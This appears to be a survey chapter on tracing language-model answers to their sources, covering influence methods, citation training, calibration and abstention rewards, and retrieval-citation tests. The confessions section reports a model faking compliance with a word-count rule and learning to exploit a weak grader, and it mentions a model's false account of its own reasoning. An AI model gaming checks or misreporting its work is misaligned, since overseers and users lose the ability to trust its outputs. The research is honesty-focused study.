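Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, found that the training documents with the most influence on a correct factual answer often do not state the fact. They applied an influence method called TrackStar to a model with 8 billion parameters and all 365 million passages in its training corpus, and compared the results with those of a BM25 keyword search on about 5,400 facts.

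| Result for the top ten passages | BM25 | TrackStar |
|---|---|---|
| Facts with at least one passage that states the fact | 84.5% | 51.5% |
| Average rise in the right answer's probability after one more training step on a passage | 0.83 points | 2.11 points |

On a full training corpus, keyword search was better than TrackStar at finding text that supported a claim (corroborative attribution) but worse at finding text that influenced the model (contributive attribution). The test in the second row has a weakness, because training on a passage in an extra step at the end may not have the same effect as the passage had when the model first learned the fact.

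Some of the influential passages suggest that a "recalled" answer was a guess. When prompted for where Alemayehu Shumye died, the model correctly answered "Addis Ababa", but the top passage was about a different man named Alemayehu. Chang and colleagues suggest that the model may fall back on associations between names and nationalities when it lacks information about the person. When the model was wrong, only 7.1% of the top passages stated its answer, and many of those answers were acceptable alternatives. Far more passages matched only part of the question or answer, as expected if the model was guessing from fragments.

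Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, checked influence functions against retraining, which is feasible only for small models. They trained one GPT-2-type model on Wikipedia and another on Wikipedia without the sentences that supported a set of facts. For a fact such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland, they removed every sentence that mentioned both names, and any that mentioned only one if that name was fairly rare.

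Accuracy on 3,221 facts fell only from 20.5% to 17.3%, but more answers changed than that difference suggests. The first model got about 660 facts right. The second got 261 of those wrong but gained others, in some cases because removing "Warsaw" had eliminated a plausible wrong answer to questions about other capitals. Roughly 400 answers therefore stayed correct after the direct evidence for them was removed. The filter probably missed some sentences that used unusual names, and a multiple-choice test allows lucky guesses, but some of these answers must have rested on indirect evidence, so an answer can look like recall even when no sentence in the corpus states it.

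Sindlinger and colleagues then ran influence functions on the facts that the second model had lost. At most 26% of the ten top-ranked sentences mentioned both names, or 35% for another model trained on openly licensed text. The same methods reached 86% on one grammatical construction. With one of the methods, about two-thirds of the top sentences for the Wikipedia model mentioned only one of the names. Some of these may have mattered too, since the filter had also removed sentences with a single rare name. A high influence score is a reason to inspect a document, but it is far from proof that the model learned the fact from it.

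### Training a model to name its documents

Source-aware training adds the missing source labels to the training corpus. Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024), in *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, generated 100,000 short documents about invented people, with each fact in exactly one document. They gave each document an identifier made from the surnames in it, such as "bro-goo-aus-joh". They continued pretraining a 1.1-billion-parameter model on these documents, then trained it to answer questions about half of them and give the source document's identifier with each answer. They tested it on questions about the other half.

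When the identifier appeared once, at the start or end of a document, the model mostly failed to cite documents from the second half. When it followed every sentence, the model answered 88.8% of the questions correctly, and its first choice of identifier was right for 47.3% of those correct answers. The model also did reasonably well with a single identifier at the end if it learned to recite the rest of the document before citing it. The training data had to include several shuffled copies of each document, and repeating the identifiers made the model worse at predicting ordinary text.

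Tracing claims to real documents is harder. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CitePretrain*, used titles as identifiers for Wikipedia articles, web pages, scientific papers and invented documents. Appending the title to each document, which they call passive indexing, taught the model little about citing. Their alternative, active indexing, adds synthetic exercises in which the model answers questions about a named document and writes answers that cite their source documents. These are the shares of correct citations for a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters, with GPT-4.1 for comparison.

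| Source of the facts | Passive indexing | Active indexing | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 24.1% | 30.9% | 23.0% |
| Web pages | 8.9% | 29.3% | 0% |
| Scientific papers | 2.4% | 32.6% | 0% |
| Invented documents | 2.4% | 24.4% | Not tested |

The comparison puts GPT-4.1 at a disadvantage because it was not trained on these titles as labels. Huang and colleagues also restricted their own models to existing titles, so those models could not invent a reference. The exercises added 2.75 billion tokens to a corpus of 390 million.

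A model could score well by guessing a title that resembles the answer. Huang and colleagues tested for this with a model trained only on the invented documents. About 40% of its citations were correct even when hundreds of other titles resembled the answer more closely than the right one did, so the model had learned links between facts and documents.

Those links may still not show how the model reached a particular answer. The same model named the right document 66.4% of the time when given a question and a correct answer written by someone else. It did so 54.2% of the time with its own answers, perhaps because some of them were wrong. The model can evidently identify a document from an answer it didn't write, so it could be post-rationalising its citations. This matters less in Khalifa and colleagues' experiment, because each fact had only one possible source. If a fact appears in a thousand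 documents, a correct identifier shows only that the model can name one of them.

### FakeWiki

Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026), in *DataDignity*, built a benchmark to test whether an outside tool can trace answers to their sources, using answers whose sources are known. The benchmark, FakeWiki, contains 3,537 encyclopedia articles, written by three language models, about people, places and things that don't exist. Li and colleagues continued the pretraining of nine open models on the articles and on rewritten versions of them, then asked the models about the content. The tool receives a model's response, and sometimes the question, and ranks the documents. It succeeds if the original article or a faithful rewrite is in the top ten.

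The benchmark also includes decoys that keep an article's subject and style but remove or alter the facts needed for the answer. Four of the five test conditions disguise the question, for example by placing it in a role-play scenario or surrounding it with irrelevant text.

Li and colleagues compared eleven text-search methods with two methods of their own. SteerFuse combines text similarity with a comparison between the answer and the activations the model produces when it reads each document. ScoringModel is a small network that tells real sources from decoys and other documents. They trained it on questions about 80% of the articles and tested it on the rest. The table gives average success rates across the nine models.

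| Question | Best text search | SteerFuse | ScoringModel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 55.7% | 69.2% | 77.2% |
| Words replaced by a code | 39.1% | 30.5% | 44.4% |
| Role-play | 42.9% | 50.1% | 62.5% |
| Irrelevant text added | 36.7% | 47.0% | 59.2% |
| Indirect wording | 12.0% | 14.5% | 17.7% |
| Average | 37.3% | 42.3% | 52.2% |

The text-search column shows the best result from the eleven methods for each model and condition, which favors text search. ScoringModel still beat it in 41 of 45 cases. Almost all of SteerFuse's gain from combining its two signals came from text similarity, so the activations usually added little.

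These results are for a few thousand articles that the models had been trained on recently and repeatedly, whereas a real corpus has billions. Even with ten attempts, the best method missed the source for almost a quarter of plain questions. FakeWiki's subjects are also invented, which avoids the overlapping sources that make real facts hard to trace. Li and colleagues describe a high rank as evidence of support, not a definitive claim about what caused the output.

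### Whether a model can vouch for its own sources

*The Data Provenance–Parametric Divide in Large Language Models*, a position paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, argues that weights "can no longer serve as reliable witnesses of factual provenance" as models train on more synthetic text. It proposes that, in factual settings, a system should state a claim only if it can point to identified evidence that entails the claim, and should otherwise abstain. One part of the system would write claims and a separate part would authorise them. The title of Radu and Rocher's (2026) correspondence in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, *Attributing and situating knowledge cannot be left to language models*, suggests a similar view.

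The citation experiments are evidence against the strongest form of this view. Training can store usable links from facts to documents in a model's weights, and Huang and colleagues found that citations improved with larger models and more synthetic exercises, with no sign of levelling off. Ordinary models cite sources poorly partly because of how developers train them.

But the position paper is right about reliability for now. With active indexing, about 70% of the 7-billion-parameter model's citations were still wrong, and no one has shown that the method works on a corpus of trillions of tokens. Better citation would not solve the problem of synthetic text either. If a web page gave an opening date for the bridge that another model had made up, a model trained on that page could cite it correctly, but the date would still have no basis.

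The proposed rule would block true claims whose evidence the system can't find, and valid inferences whose steps the checker can't verify. It would also show only that a claim has support, not where the model got it. That would be enough for many users, and the two approaches can work together. A model trained to cite could suggest a document from memory, and a separate program could open the document and check the claim before the user sees it.

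## Experiments in training models to mark doubt and support

Developers can also change what post-training rewards. Research teams have rewarded models for stating their confidence accurately, declining questions they would get wrong, labelling the support for a sentence and admitting that they broke an instruction. A person or an automated system has to grade each of these behaviours, and a model can learn only what the grader can check.

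### Rewarding honest confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model to reason about a question and then write both an answer and a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1. With $a = 1$ for a right answer and $a = 0$ for a wrong one, the reward is

$$R = a - (q - a)^2$$

The squared term is the Brier score. Suppose a model says the bridge opened in 1932, but it opened in 1934. If the model states 90% confidence, the reward is $0 - 0.9^2 = -0.81$. If it states 30%, the reward is $0 - 0.3^2 = -0.09$. Ordinary right-or-wrong grading gives both answers the same reward.

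| Answer | Stated confidence | Right-or-wrong reward | Reward with the Brier term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 90% | 1 | 0.99 |
| Right | 30% | 1 | 0.51 |
| Wrong | 30% | 0 | −0.09 |
| Wrong | 90% | 0 | −0.81 |

Damani and colleagues prove that a model can't game this reward by deliberately giving a wrong answer with 0% confidence, even though that would be perfectly calibrated. If an answer has a probability $p$ of being right and the model states a confidence of $q = p$, the expected Brier penalty is $p(1-p)$, so the expected reward is $p - p(1-p) = p^2$. This is zero for an answer that is certain to be wrong and rises with $p$, so the best policy is to give the answer most likely to be right and state its true probability.

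The proof depends on the penalty having a limit. A logarithmic penalty grows without bound as confidence in a wrong answer approaches 100%. Under that penalty, an honest answer at 30% confidence would earn about $0.30 - 0.61 = -0.31$ on average, so a deliberate error would be the better choice. Damani and colleagues warn that earlier methods that rewarded calibration alone could also encourage deliberate errors.

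They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a base model, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require facts from two paragraphs. A third of the questions came with both relevant paragraphs, a third with one and a third with neither. Every question also came with irrelevant paragraphs. They trained a second copy with a reward for correctness only, and repeated the comparison on maths problems. Each cell below gives accuracy, then calibration error, which is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy after sorting the answers into ten confidence bands.

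| Training set and test set | Base model | Correctness reward | Correctness and Brier |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, tested on HotpotQA | 39.7%, 0.53 | 63.0%, 0.37 | 62.1%, 0.03 |
| HotpotQA, tested on six other datasets | 53.3%, 0.40 | 53.9%, 0.46 | 56.2%, 0.21 |
| Maths, tested on maths | 56.1%, 0.39 | 72.9%, 0.26 | 72.7%, 0.10 |
| Maths, tested on five other datasets | 47.8%, 0.45 | 52.5%, 0.49 | 50.9%, 0.25 |

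Adding the Brier term barely reduced accuracy on the kind of question the model was trained on. The model trained only for correctness on HotpotQA had a calibration error of 0.37, the same as a model that is right 63% of the time but always gives 100% confidence. Its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.50, so it separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance.

The fall to 0.03 is less impressive than it looks, because much of the improvement came from getting the average confidence right. A model that stated 62% confidence in every answer would also be well calibrated on HotpotQA, with a Brier score of about 0.24. The trained model scored 0.21, with an AUROC of 0.69, so it did learn to separate good answers from bad ones.

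An average gap of 21 to 25 percentage points remained on unfamiliar datasets. When Damani and colleagues sampled several answers to the same question, the model's confidence in incompatible answers often added up to more than 100%.

Most of the improvement in calibration came from the reward. Asking the correctness-trained model to analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence lowered its calibration error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the Brier term had an error of 0.09 even when told to skip the analysis. A later method, *RL-ARC* (2026), keeps the Brier score and also uses confidence that the model states during its reasoning.

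Damani and colleagues knew which relevant paragraphs were missing from each HotpotQA question, but their reward didn't use this information. A model that answered from memory because both paragraphs were missing received the same reward as one that read the answer, provided that the two answers were correct and equally confident.

### Rewarding "I don't know"

A simpler approach is to score abstention separately from right and wrong answers. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gave 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer. This is Kalai and colleagues' scoring rule with a threshold of 0.5, used as the training reward instead of stated in the question.

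The training method, GRPO, samples a group of responses to each question, then makes those with above-average rewards more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely. An "I don't know" scores 0, which is above the group average of −0.5 when the only other response is wrong and below the average of 0.5 when the only other response is right. The model therefore learns to abstain mainly on questions where its attempts fail. With a binary reward of 1 for right and −1 for everything else, a wrong answer and an abstention score the same, so training doesn't favour abstaining over answering wrongly.

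Wei and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on questions from one benchmark, CRAG, and tested them on CRAG and three others. These are the Llama model's average results.

| Setting and training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| With documents, before training | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% |
| With documents, binary reward | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% |
| With documents, three-level reward | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |
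| Without documents, before training | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| Without documents, binary reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% |
| Without documents, three-level reward | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |

When the model had documents, the three-level reward led to about 29 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions than the binary reward, but also about 8 fewer right ones. Whether this is an improvement depends on the use. Wei and colleagues' method does best on their main measure, the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, which is expected because the reward trains the model to maximize that same difference.

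Raising the reward for abstaining made the model abstain more often and give fewer wrong answers. On CRAG with documents, a reward of −0.5 for "I don't know" led the model to abstain on 15.4% of questions and get 26.9% wrong. At 0, it abstained on 24.0% and got 19.4% wrong, and at 0.5 it abstained on 33.7% and got 15.8% wrong.

Fixed labels worked less well than a reward that follows the model's progress. For comparison, Wei and colleagues used an older method, R-Tuning, in which they sampled 256 answers to each training question, relabelled the question "I don't know" if none was right, and trained the model to imitate the labels. On a set of school maths problems that neither model had trained on, the R-Tuning model declined 91.3% of the questions, although the original model could solve 83.0% of the set. The model trained with the three-level reward solved 84.6% and declined 2.7%. Imitation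 had apparently taught the R-Tuning model to write "I don't know" when a question looked unfamiliar, whether or not it could work out the answer.

### Reasoning training and unanswerable questions

Models should also withhold an answer when a question has none or leaves out something essential. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) brings together 20 datasets with over 35,000 unanswerable questions. One example is how much prednisone to give a dog prescribed 5 milligrams per kilogram, when the dog's weight isn't given. Other questions contain a false premise or concern events after the model's training. For maths and science, Kirichenko and colleagues deleted everything before the final question in ordinary problems.

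They measured the share of these questions on which a model held back, counting caveats and requests for details as well as "I don't know". Another model scored the responses and agreed with human annotators on 88% of a checked sample.

One study compared two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1.1 32B, with the ordinary assistants they were built from, to isolate the effect of reasoning training. Abstention was 24% lower on average in the reasoning models. It fell even on maths and science questions, the subjects reasoning training concentrates on. Giving s1.1 more tokens for reasoning improved its accuracy on answerable questions but left abstention unchanged or made it worse.

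The reasoning models often invented the missing details and calculated with them. In the dog's case, a model would assume a weight of 20 kilograms and correctly arrive at 100 milligrams. The correct arithmetic may make the answer more convincing, even though the weight is a guess.

Kirichenko and colleagues also tested Tülu 3, an open model family whose developers released the version produced by each stage of post-training. The earlier stages raised abstention on most kinds of question, except those with missing context. The final stage, reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, lowered abstention, as one would expect from the argument about right-or-wrong grading.

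The reasoning models expressed uncertainty more often in their chains of thought than in their final answers, so some of it didn't reach the user. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise reports that reasoning models can internally distinguish solvable problems from unsolvable ones but fail to abstain on the unsolvable ones. A system prompt that described when to abstain improved abstention in both ordinary and reasoning models, with little increase in needless refusals.

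The 24% drop may not apply to models released since. The benchmark's original tests included no model from 2026, and even then, varying the reasoning effort of OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results. Evidence on later models is also mixed. GPT-5-mini abstained far more often on SimpleQA than the older o4-mini, but the frontier models in Kalai and colleagues' February 2026 test still guessed too often. Neither result compares a model with its version from before reasoning training, so they don't show whether such training still reduces abstention.

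TruthRL shows that a reward can make models abstain from answering again, but mostly on questions that have a known answer. A model can learn that it often gets questions about obscure films wrong without learning to notice when it hasn't been given a fact it needs, such as a dog's weight.

### Labels for how a source supports a sentence

Readers need to know what supports a claim as well as how doubtful it is. In *GenProve*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026), a different team from TruthRL's, trained a model to mark the support for each factual sentence as it writes. After each one, the model adds one or more triples, each containing a document number, a sentence number and one of three labels.

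- **Quotation** means that the answer copies or closely paraphrases the source sentence.
- **Compression** means that it condenses one or more source sentences.
- **Inference** means that it states a conclusion that the source supports but does not spell out.

If a leaflet says that work on the bridge began in 1928 and took four years, the sentence "The bridge opened in 1932" should carry two triples, both labelled Inference.

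The training dataset, ReFInE, builds on an existing collection of questions, documents and long answers. GPT-4o took each finished answer sentence and the documents as input and generated candidate triples for that sentence. Three annotators removed malformed examples, and three experts checked whether the cited sentences supported the answer and whether the labels were right. The final dataset contains 22,138 triples in roughly 2,900 answers.

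Qwen3-8B first learned to imitate the labelled answers. It was then trained with GRPO, which rewarded wording that resembled the reference answer and triples that matched the reference triples. A triple counted as correct only if its document, sentence and label all matched. The scores below are F1 out of 100, and both wrong and missing triples lower them.

| Model | Quotation | Compression | Inference |
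|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B before training | 48.7 | 7.7 | 11.3 |
| GenProve | 65.3 | 25.8 | 29.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 57.9 | 8.7 | 1.3 |
| GPT-5 | 27.4 | 14.8 | 3.6 |

All four models were much worse at marking conclusions than at marking copied text. The gap between GenProve and the commercial models is harder to interpret, because GenProve was trained on thousands of labels from the same annotators, while the others were only prompted. The line between a close paraphrase (Quotation) and a condensed one (Compression) is partly a convention, so a model can lose points for drawing it elsewhere.

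GenProve usually found the right document. Its F1 was 92.4 when only the document number had to match, but 51.2 for complete triples across all labels. Its errors included omitting triples, choosing the wrong label and citing a sentence on the right topic that did not contain the fact. In one case it correctly wrote that koalas mainly eat eucalyptus leaves but cited the wrong document.

Imitation raised F1 for the triples from 32.5 to 50.5, and reinforcement learning added less than a point. When Jingxuan Wei and colleagues removed the reward for wording and rewarded only support, F1 rose to 60.3, but the answers got worse, resembling the reference answers much less.

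Even the experts' labels contain mistakes. In one example used to illustrate the Inference label, the answer is that five footballers each scored eleven Premier League hat-tricks, but in the cited sentences only two of them have eleven and the others have eight or nine.

A deeper limitation is that the labels describe how a sentence relates to a source, not how a model came to write it. GPT-4o assigned them to existing sentences by comparing texts, without access to the process that produced those sentences. The trained model's reward is also based on comparing texts, so a post-rationalised citation labelled Quotation can receive the full reward. Similarly, a model can remember a conclusion, find premises that support it and correctly label the result Inference without having inferred the conclusion from them.

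In Worledge and colleagues' terms, these labels record corroboration, not contribution. They still help a reader, who can check a quotation at a glance but has to think through an inference. But no label marks a claim as recalled or baseless. The instructions require a triple for every factual sentence, so a model that adds something from memory must either leave out the label, which counts as an error, or attach a source that may not support the sentence.

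### Confessions

In the experiments described so far, the grader scored an answer together with its confidence or its labels. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) scores the answer separately from the model's report on it. After a version of GPT-5 Thinking has answered, a system message prompts it to write a second output, the confession. In it, the model lists the instructions that its answer should have followed, says whether the answer followed each one, and notes any uncertainties or difficult judgement calls.

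A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty and completeness, and this score never affects the reward for the answer. If the model cheats in its answer and admits it, the admission earns a reward and does not lower the reward for the answer.

In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" after an 11-word opening sentence, which made the letter look as if it followed the rule. The model reported in its confession that the letter had broken the rule.

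OpenAI tested the model on datasets designed to provoke cheating, broken instructions and hallucination. On average, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. This figure depends on both how often the model misbehaved and how often it then failed to confess, so it isn't the share of misbehavior that went unconfessed. That share would be about 9% if the model misbehaved in half of all cases, and 44% if it misbehaved in a tenth. OpenAI attributes almost all the failures to confess to confusion, for example where an instruction was ambiguous or the model didn't detect its mistake.

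A second experiment used a weak grader for both the answers and the confessions. The model learned to exploit the grader in its answers, so their scores rose with the weak grader and fell with a stronger one. The confessions became more accurate even though their grader was equally exploitable, and by the end the model admitted nearly every violation. This is encouraging for source reports because it suggests that a report with its own reward can stay honest even when the answer does not.

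Confession training also doesn't need a record of whether the model complied. The grader rewards a structured account backed by evidence, and OpenAI assumes that a true account is usually easier to produce than a false one that would pass inspection. That assumption is plausible for word counts, which anyone can check against the letter, but doubtful for the origin of a claim. A grader reading the transcript would have found nothing wrong with Claude 3.5 Haiku's false account of how it added two numbers. It would be just as hard to fault "I took the date from the leaflet" when the leaflet contains the date, even if the model got it elsewhere.

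OpenAI describes the work as a proof of concept, done with limited computation and data. Confessions reveal bad behaviour but don't prevent it, and they concern whether a model followed its instructions. A user could make source use part of those instructions by writing "answer only from the leaflet", but the grader would still need a way to tell whether the model had obeyed.

### The shortage of origin labels

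The methods differ in what a grader must have before it can hand out a reward.

| Method | What the grader needs | What it can't tell from this |
|---|---|---|
| Brier reward | The correct answer | Why the model was confident |
| TruthRL | The correct answer and a way to recognise abstention | Why the model declined |
| GenProve | A reference answer with labelled support | Whether the cited sentence produced the claim |
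| Confessions | The instructions, the answer and the report | Anything that left no mark on the text |

Training for calibration and abstention is relatively easy because correct answers are plentiful. Labeling support takes more work, but an expert can still do it by reading. Reading is not enough to label a sentence's origin, because the same sentence can have any of the four origins.

Experimenters can label the source of a model's answers by controlling what it can draw on. Brink and colleagues did this by leaving only one possible source for each answer.

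A grader could cover all four origins by using invented subjects. For a fictional bridge, a developer could put the opening date in the input, teach it to the model through further training, supply only premises that imply it, or provide nothing. The developer would then know whether "I read it", "I remember it", "I worked it out" or "I'm guessing" was the correct report, and could reward the model for giving it.

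A model might still learn to report which sources were available rather than which one it used. It might also learn reports that work only for invented bridges. Damani and colleagues' results give some reason to expect the second problem, since the model they trained on HotpotQA had a calibration error seven times higher on other datasets than on HotpotQA.

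## Controlled tests of retrieval and citations

A RAG system gives experimenters much of the control they need to test origin labels. Software chooses the documents and places them in the model's input, so an experimenter can record exactly what the model received, change one fact and ask the same question again.

### From a question to a cited answer

The system that Wallat and colleagues used to study citations is a typical example.

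1. **Query.** A user asks a question. Theirs came from Natural Questions, a collection of real questions with answers in Wikipedia.
2. **Search.** The software has already cut Wikipedia into chunks of 100 tokens and put the page title at the start of each. BM25, the keyword formula that OLMoTrace also uses, picks the 30 chunks that best match the question.
3. **Ranking.** A neural network called ColBERT v2 compares those 30 chunks with the question more closely, and the software keeps the top five.
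4. **Insertion.** The software pastes the five chunks into the model's input, along with the question and some instructions.
5. **Answer.** The model, Cohere's Command R+, predicts which chunks are relevant and which it should cite, then writes an answer without citations.
6. **Citation.** The model writes the answer again with citations.

The software can log the first four steps completely. After that, the model draws on both the chunks and its weights, so the log shows that a chunk was available but not that the model used it. If the search missed the right page, the model may answer from memory or guess, and still cite pages about other bridges.

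### Three ways to attach a citation

Many systems have the model write its own citations, usually as bracketed numbers that refer to passages in the input. *SAFE* (2025) distinguishes this from model-driven attribution, in which a model names sources from its internal knowledge. Software can reject a number that matches no passage, but factors other than a passage's content can influence which number the model writes.

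Abolghasemi (2026), in *Evaluation of bias and robustness in search and conversational systems*, labelled each passage as written by a human or a language model. In one test, Llama 3 8B received human-written passages that contained the answer and machine-rewritten passages that did not. With accurate labels, 59.9% of its citations were correct. Swapping the labels without changing the text reduced this to 44.8%, while the share of correct answers fell only from 79.0% to 76.2%. GPT-4 and Mistral 7B also favoured passages labelled as human. All three are old models, but the result shows that citations can change a good deal while answer accuracy hardly changes.

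Other systems add citations after writing the answer, by running a second search for documents that match it. Wallat and colleagues call these citations unfaithful by design, because the second search has no effect on the answer. A citation may happen to point to a passage that the model used, but it is not evidence that the model used it.

In a third method, the model quotes its evidence and software searches for the quotation. If the software accepts only exact matches, the reader can be sure that the quoted words appear in the cited passage. *Evidence Attribution in Visual Document Understanding without Coordinates or Region Labels* (Liu, Zhang and Xiao, 2026) adapts this method to images of pages. One program divides each page into blocks, such as paragraphs and tables, and another matches each quotation to a similar block. This approach can handle tables and imperfect text, but it loses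 the guarantee of exact matching because it returns a block even if the model made up the quotation.

| How the system makes the citation | What software can guarantee | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| The model writes a passage number | The passage was in the input | Whether it supports the claim, and whether the model used it |
| A second search adds sources to the finished answer | The source exists | Whether it supports the claim, unless a further check confirms this; whether the model used it |
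| The model quotes and software finds the exact words | The words are in the passage | Whether the quotation supports the claim, and whether the model used it |

### Right answers with wrong locations

A model that has read the answer in a document may still be unable to point to where it appears. *CiteVQA* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 1,897 questions about 711 PDFs averaging about 41 pages. Each model received images of the pages and had to return an answer and the coordinates of a box around each paragraph, table or figure that supported it.

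The main measure, Strict Attributed Accuracy, requires both the answer and its evidence to be right. Another model must rate the answer at least 4 out of 5. For the evidence, either that model must rate its relevance at least 4, or the boxes must include at least 60% of the crucial evidence.

| Model | Average answer rating, out of 100 | Answer and location both right |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 86.1 | 76.0% |
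| GPT-5.4 | 87.1 | 59.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 72.3 | 22.5% |

The first column averages ratings, so subtracting the second column from it doesn't give the share of right answers with wrong locations. In many citations, even the page was wrong. According to The Decoder's *AI models often give the right answers but point to the wrong sources*, the Gemini 3 models found the right page in over 87% of cases and Qwen3-VL-235B in just under 58%.

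A model that gives the wrong location for its answer may still have found the answer in the document rather than recalled it from memory. Ma and colleagues discarded questions that Qwen3-VL-235B could answer without the document, so the models probably found most of their correct answers there.

Part of the problem is the citation format. Liu and colleagues (a different team from OLMoTrace's) gave six open models the same questions and pages, but let them quote their evidence instead of writing coordinates. They used 719 of the single-document questions, after checking that the evidence was still in the PDFs. The models found at most 8.1% of the necessary evidence with coordinates and between 25.9% and 46.9% with quotations. The share of correct answers without adequate evidence fell from 82–97% to 39–65%, while answer quality changed little.

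The models therefore had information about location that they couldn't express as coordinates. A model that is bad at writing coordinates can draw a box around the wrong paragraph, which Ma and colleagues count as choosing the wrong evidence. They argued that box-drawing was a minor problem because imprecise edges caused only 1–5% of failures, but that figure leaves out these misplaced boxes. Quotations don't remove the problem, since even the best of the six models missed more than half of the necessary evidence.

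### How models choose what to cite

Both location tests measure whether a source supports an answer. Wallat and colleagues tested whether a model chooses citations by matching words. They had Command R+ answer questions, took a short cited phrase from each answer, such as "Emperor penguin", and added it to the end of another document. They then asked each question again. The added phrase contains no evidence, so a model that cites documents for their evidence should ignore it.

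The new answer repeated the phrase in 63–70% of cases. When it did, the model cited the altered document for the phrase 12% of the time if that was a random document, 57% if the model had earlier judged it relevant but not cited it, and 55% if the model had cited it for something else.

These percentages do not measure how often a model answers from memory, because the model could have read "Emperor penguin" in the right passage and then cited another passage with the same words. The relevant documents may also have supported the phrase before they were altered, and Wallat and colleagues report no control run with the unaltered documents. The result for random documents is harder to dismiss, and suggests that matching words alone can lead a model to cite a document.

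van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked for the mechanism inside Llama 3.1 8B. They asked simple questions such as "What is the capital of Uganda?" and ran each one twice, with a document that answered it and with an irrelevant sentence of the same structure. The instructions told the model to cite only information it took from the document. van Dort and Heuss then copied activations between the runs and measured how strongly the model favoured an opening bracket, which starts a citation, over a full stop.

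In the first layers, the model appears to mark "Uganda" in the question as a name that also occurs in the document. Copying the activation at that word from one run to the other was enough to restore or break the citing behaviour, even though the question was the same in both. Many components in the middle layers then contribute, and later layers raise the probability of the bracket. The activation at the answer, "Kampala", was not among the most decisive, although one might expect it to be if the model cited the document because it had taken the answer from there.

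Citing and answering also turned out to be partly separate. When van Dort and Heuss strengthened the citation components by 20%, the model added over 90% of the citations it had missed, but the accuracy of its answers barely changed. So a developer could make a model cite more often without making it rely more on its documents.

They suggest that the model may cite and answer in parallel, but they didn't map how it produces the answer, so the two processes may overlap. Matching names also worked well in their tests because the irrelevant sentences were about other subjects. Testing with a document that names Uganda but not its capital would better show whether the model cites based on the name alone.

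### Changing a value and asking again

In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) tested whether answers depend on the retrieved passages by editing the relevant fact in them. Suppose a system answers that a bridge opened in 1932. The experimenters change 1932 to 1962 in every retrieved passage and ask again. They count the claim as coming from the passages if the new answer is 1962, and from memory if it is still 1932. They discarded cases in which the answer gave neither value, as well as questions that contained the value.

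In one case, the edited passages dated the film *Smokey and the Bandit* to 1952, but Qwen2.5 7B still answered 1977 and cited three of them. In another, the model used the edited date and answered that the first iPhone came out in 1967. That answer is absurd, but the citation correctly identifies the source of the date.

They tested six small open models, each on 800 questions from ASQA, a collection of factual questions with long answers. The percentages of claims from memory given below exclude cases that the test could not decide.

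| Model | Claims from memory | 95% interval | Memory claims with a citation | Passage claims with a citation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 1.2% | 0.6–2.6% | 17% | 12% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 6.5% | 4.5–9.3% | 44% | 53% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 8.3% | 6.1–11.2% | 95% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 8.2% | 6.0–11.2% | 100% | 96% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 13.3% | 10.4–16.9% | 89% | 93% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.7% | 12.6–19.4% | 94% | 98% |

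The four models above 1.5 billion parameters cited 89–100% of the claims they made from memory, about as often as they cited claims from the passages. A citation was therefore almost no help in telling whether a claim came from memory or from the passages. The smallest models cited fewer claims of both kinds, mainly because they often failed to follow the citation format.

Memory use rose with size among the Qwen models, although the differences between the three largest are uncertain. Llama 3.1 8B had nearly twice the rate of the similarly sized Qwen model, so size is not the only factor. Nobody knows whether the trend continues in frontier models. The test needs only a second answer and control over the passages, so researchers could run it on a closed model.

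For Qwen2.5 7B, the rate also rose when the prompt included worked examples of cited answers, from 5.4% with none to 12.6% with four. Retrieving more or fewer passages made no clear difference.

In 140 cases, about a quarter of its records, Qwen2.5 14B gave the edited value from the passage but also mentioned the value it remembered and objected to the source. Asked when the last season of *Jersey Shore* aired, it gave the edited year, 2029, but added that the dates seemed unusually high and might be an error. No other model did this more than five times. Abbas and colleagues counted these answers as coming from the passages, and leaving them out would raise Qwen's memory rate from 13.3% to 20.0%. Such replies tell the reader that the passage and the model's memory disagree. When the two agree, there is no conflict to report, and the reader still can't tell which one the answer came from.

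### What the edit measures

The rate depends on how far the edit moves a date.

| Size of the change | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|
| 2–5 years | 4.6% | 8.5% |
| 18–40 years (the default) | 8.2% | 13.3% |
| 120–200 years | 16.3% | 17.6% |

A model is more likely to reject a date that is wrong by 150 years than one that is wrong by three, and this is often sensible. The test therefore measures the model's resistance to contradiction as well as the origin of its first answer. Abbas and colleagues think the smallest change comes closest to testing origin alone.

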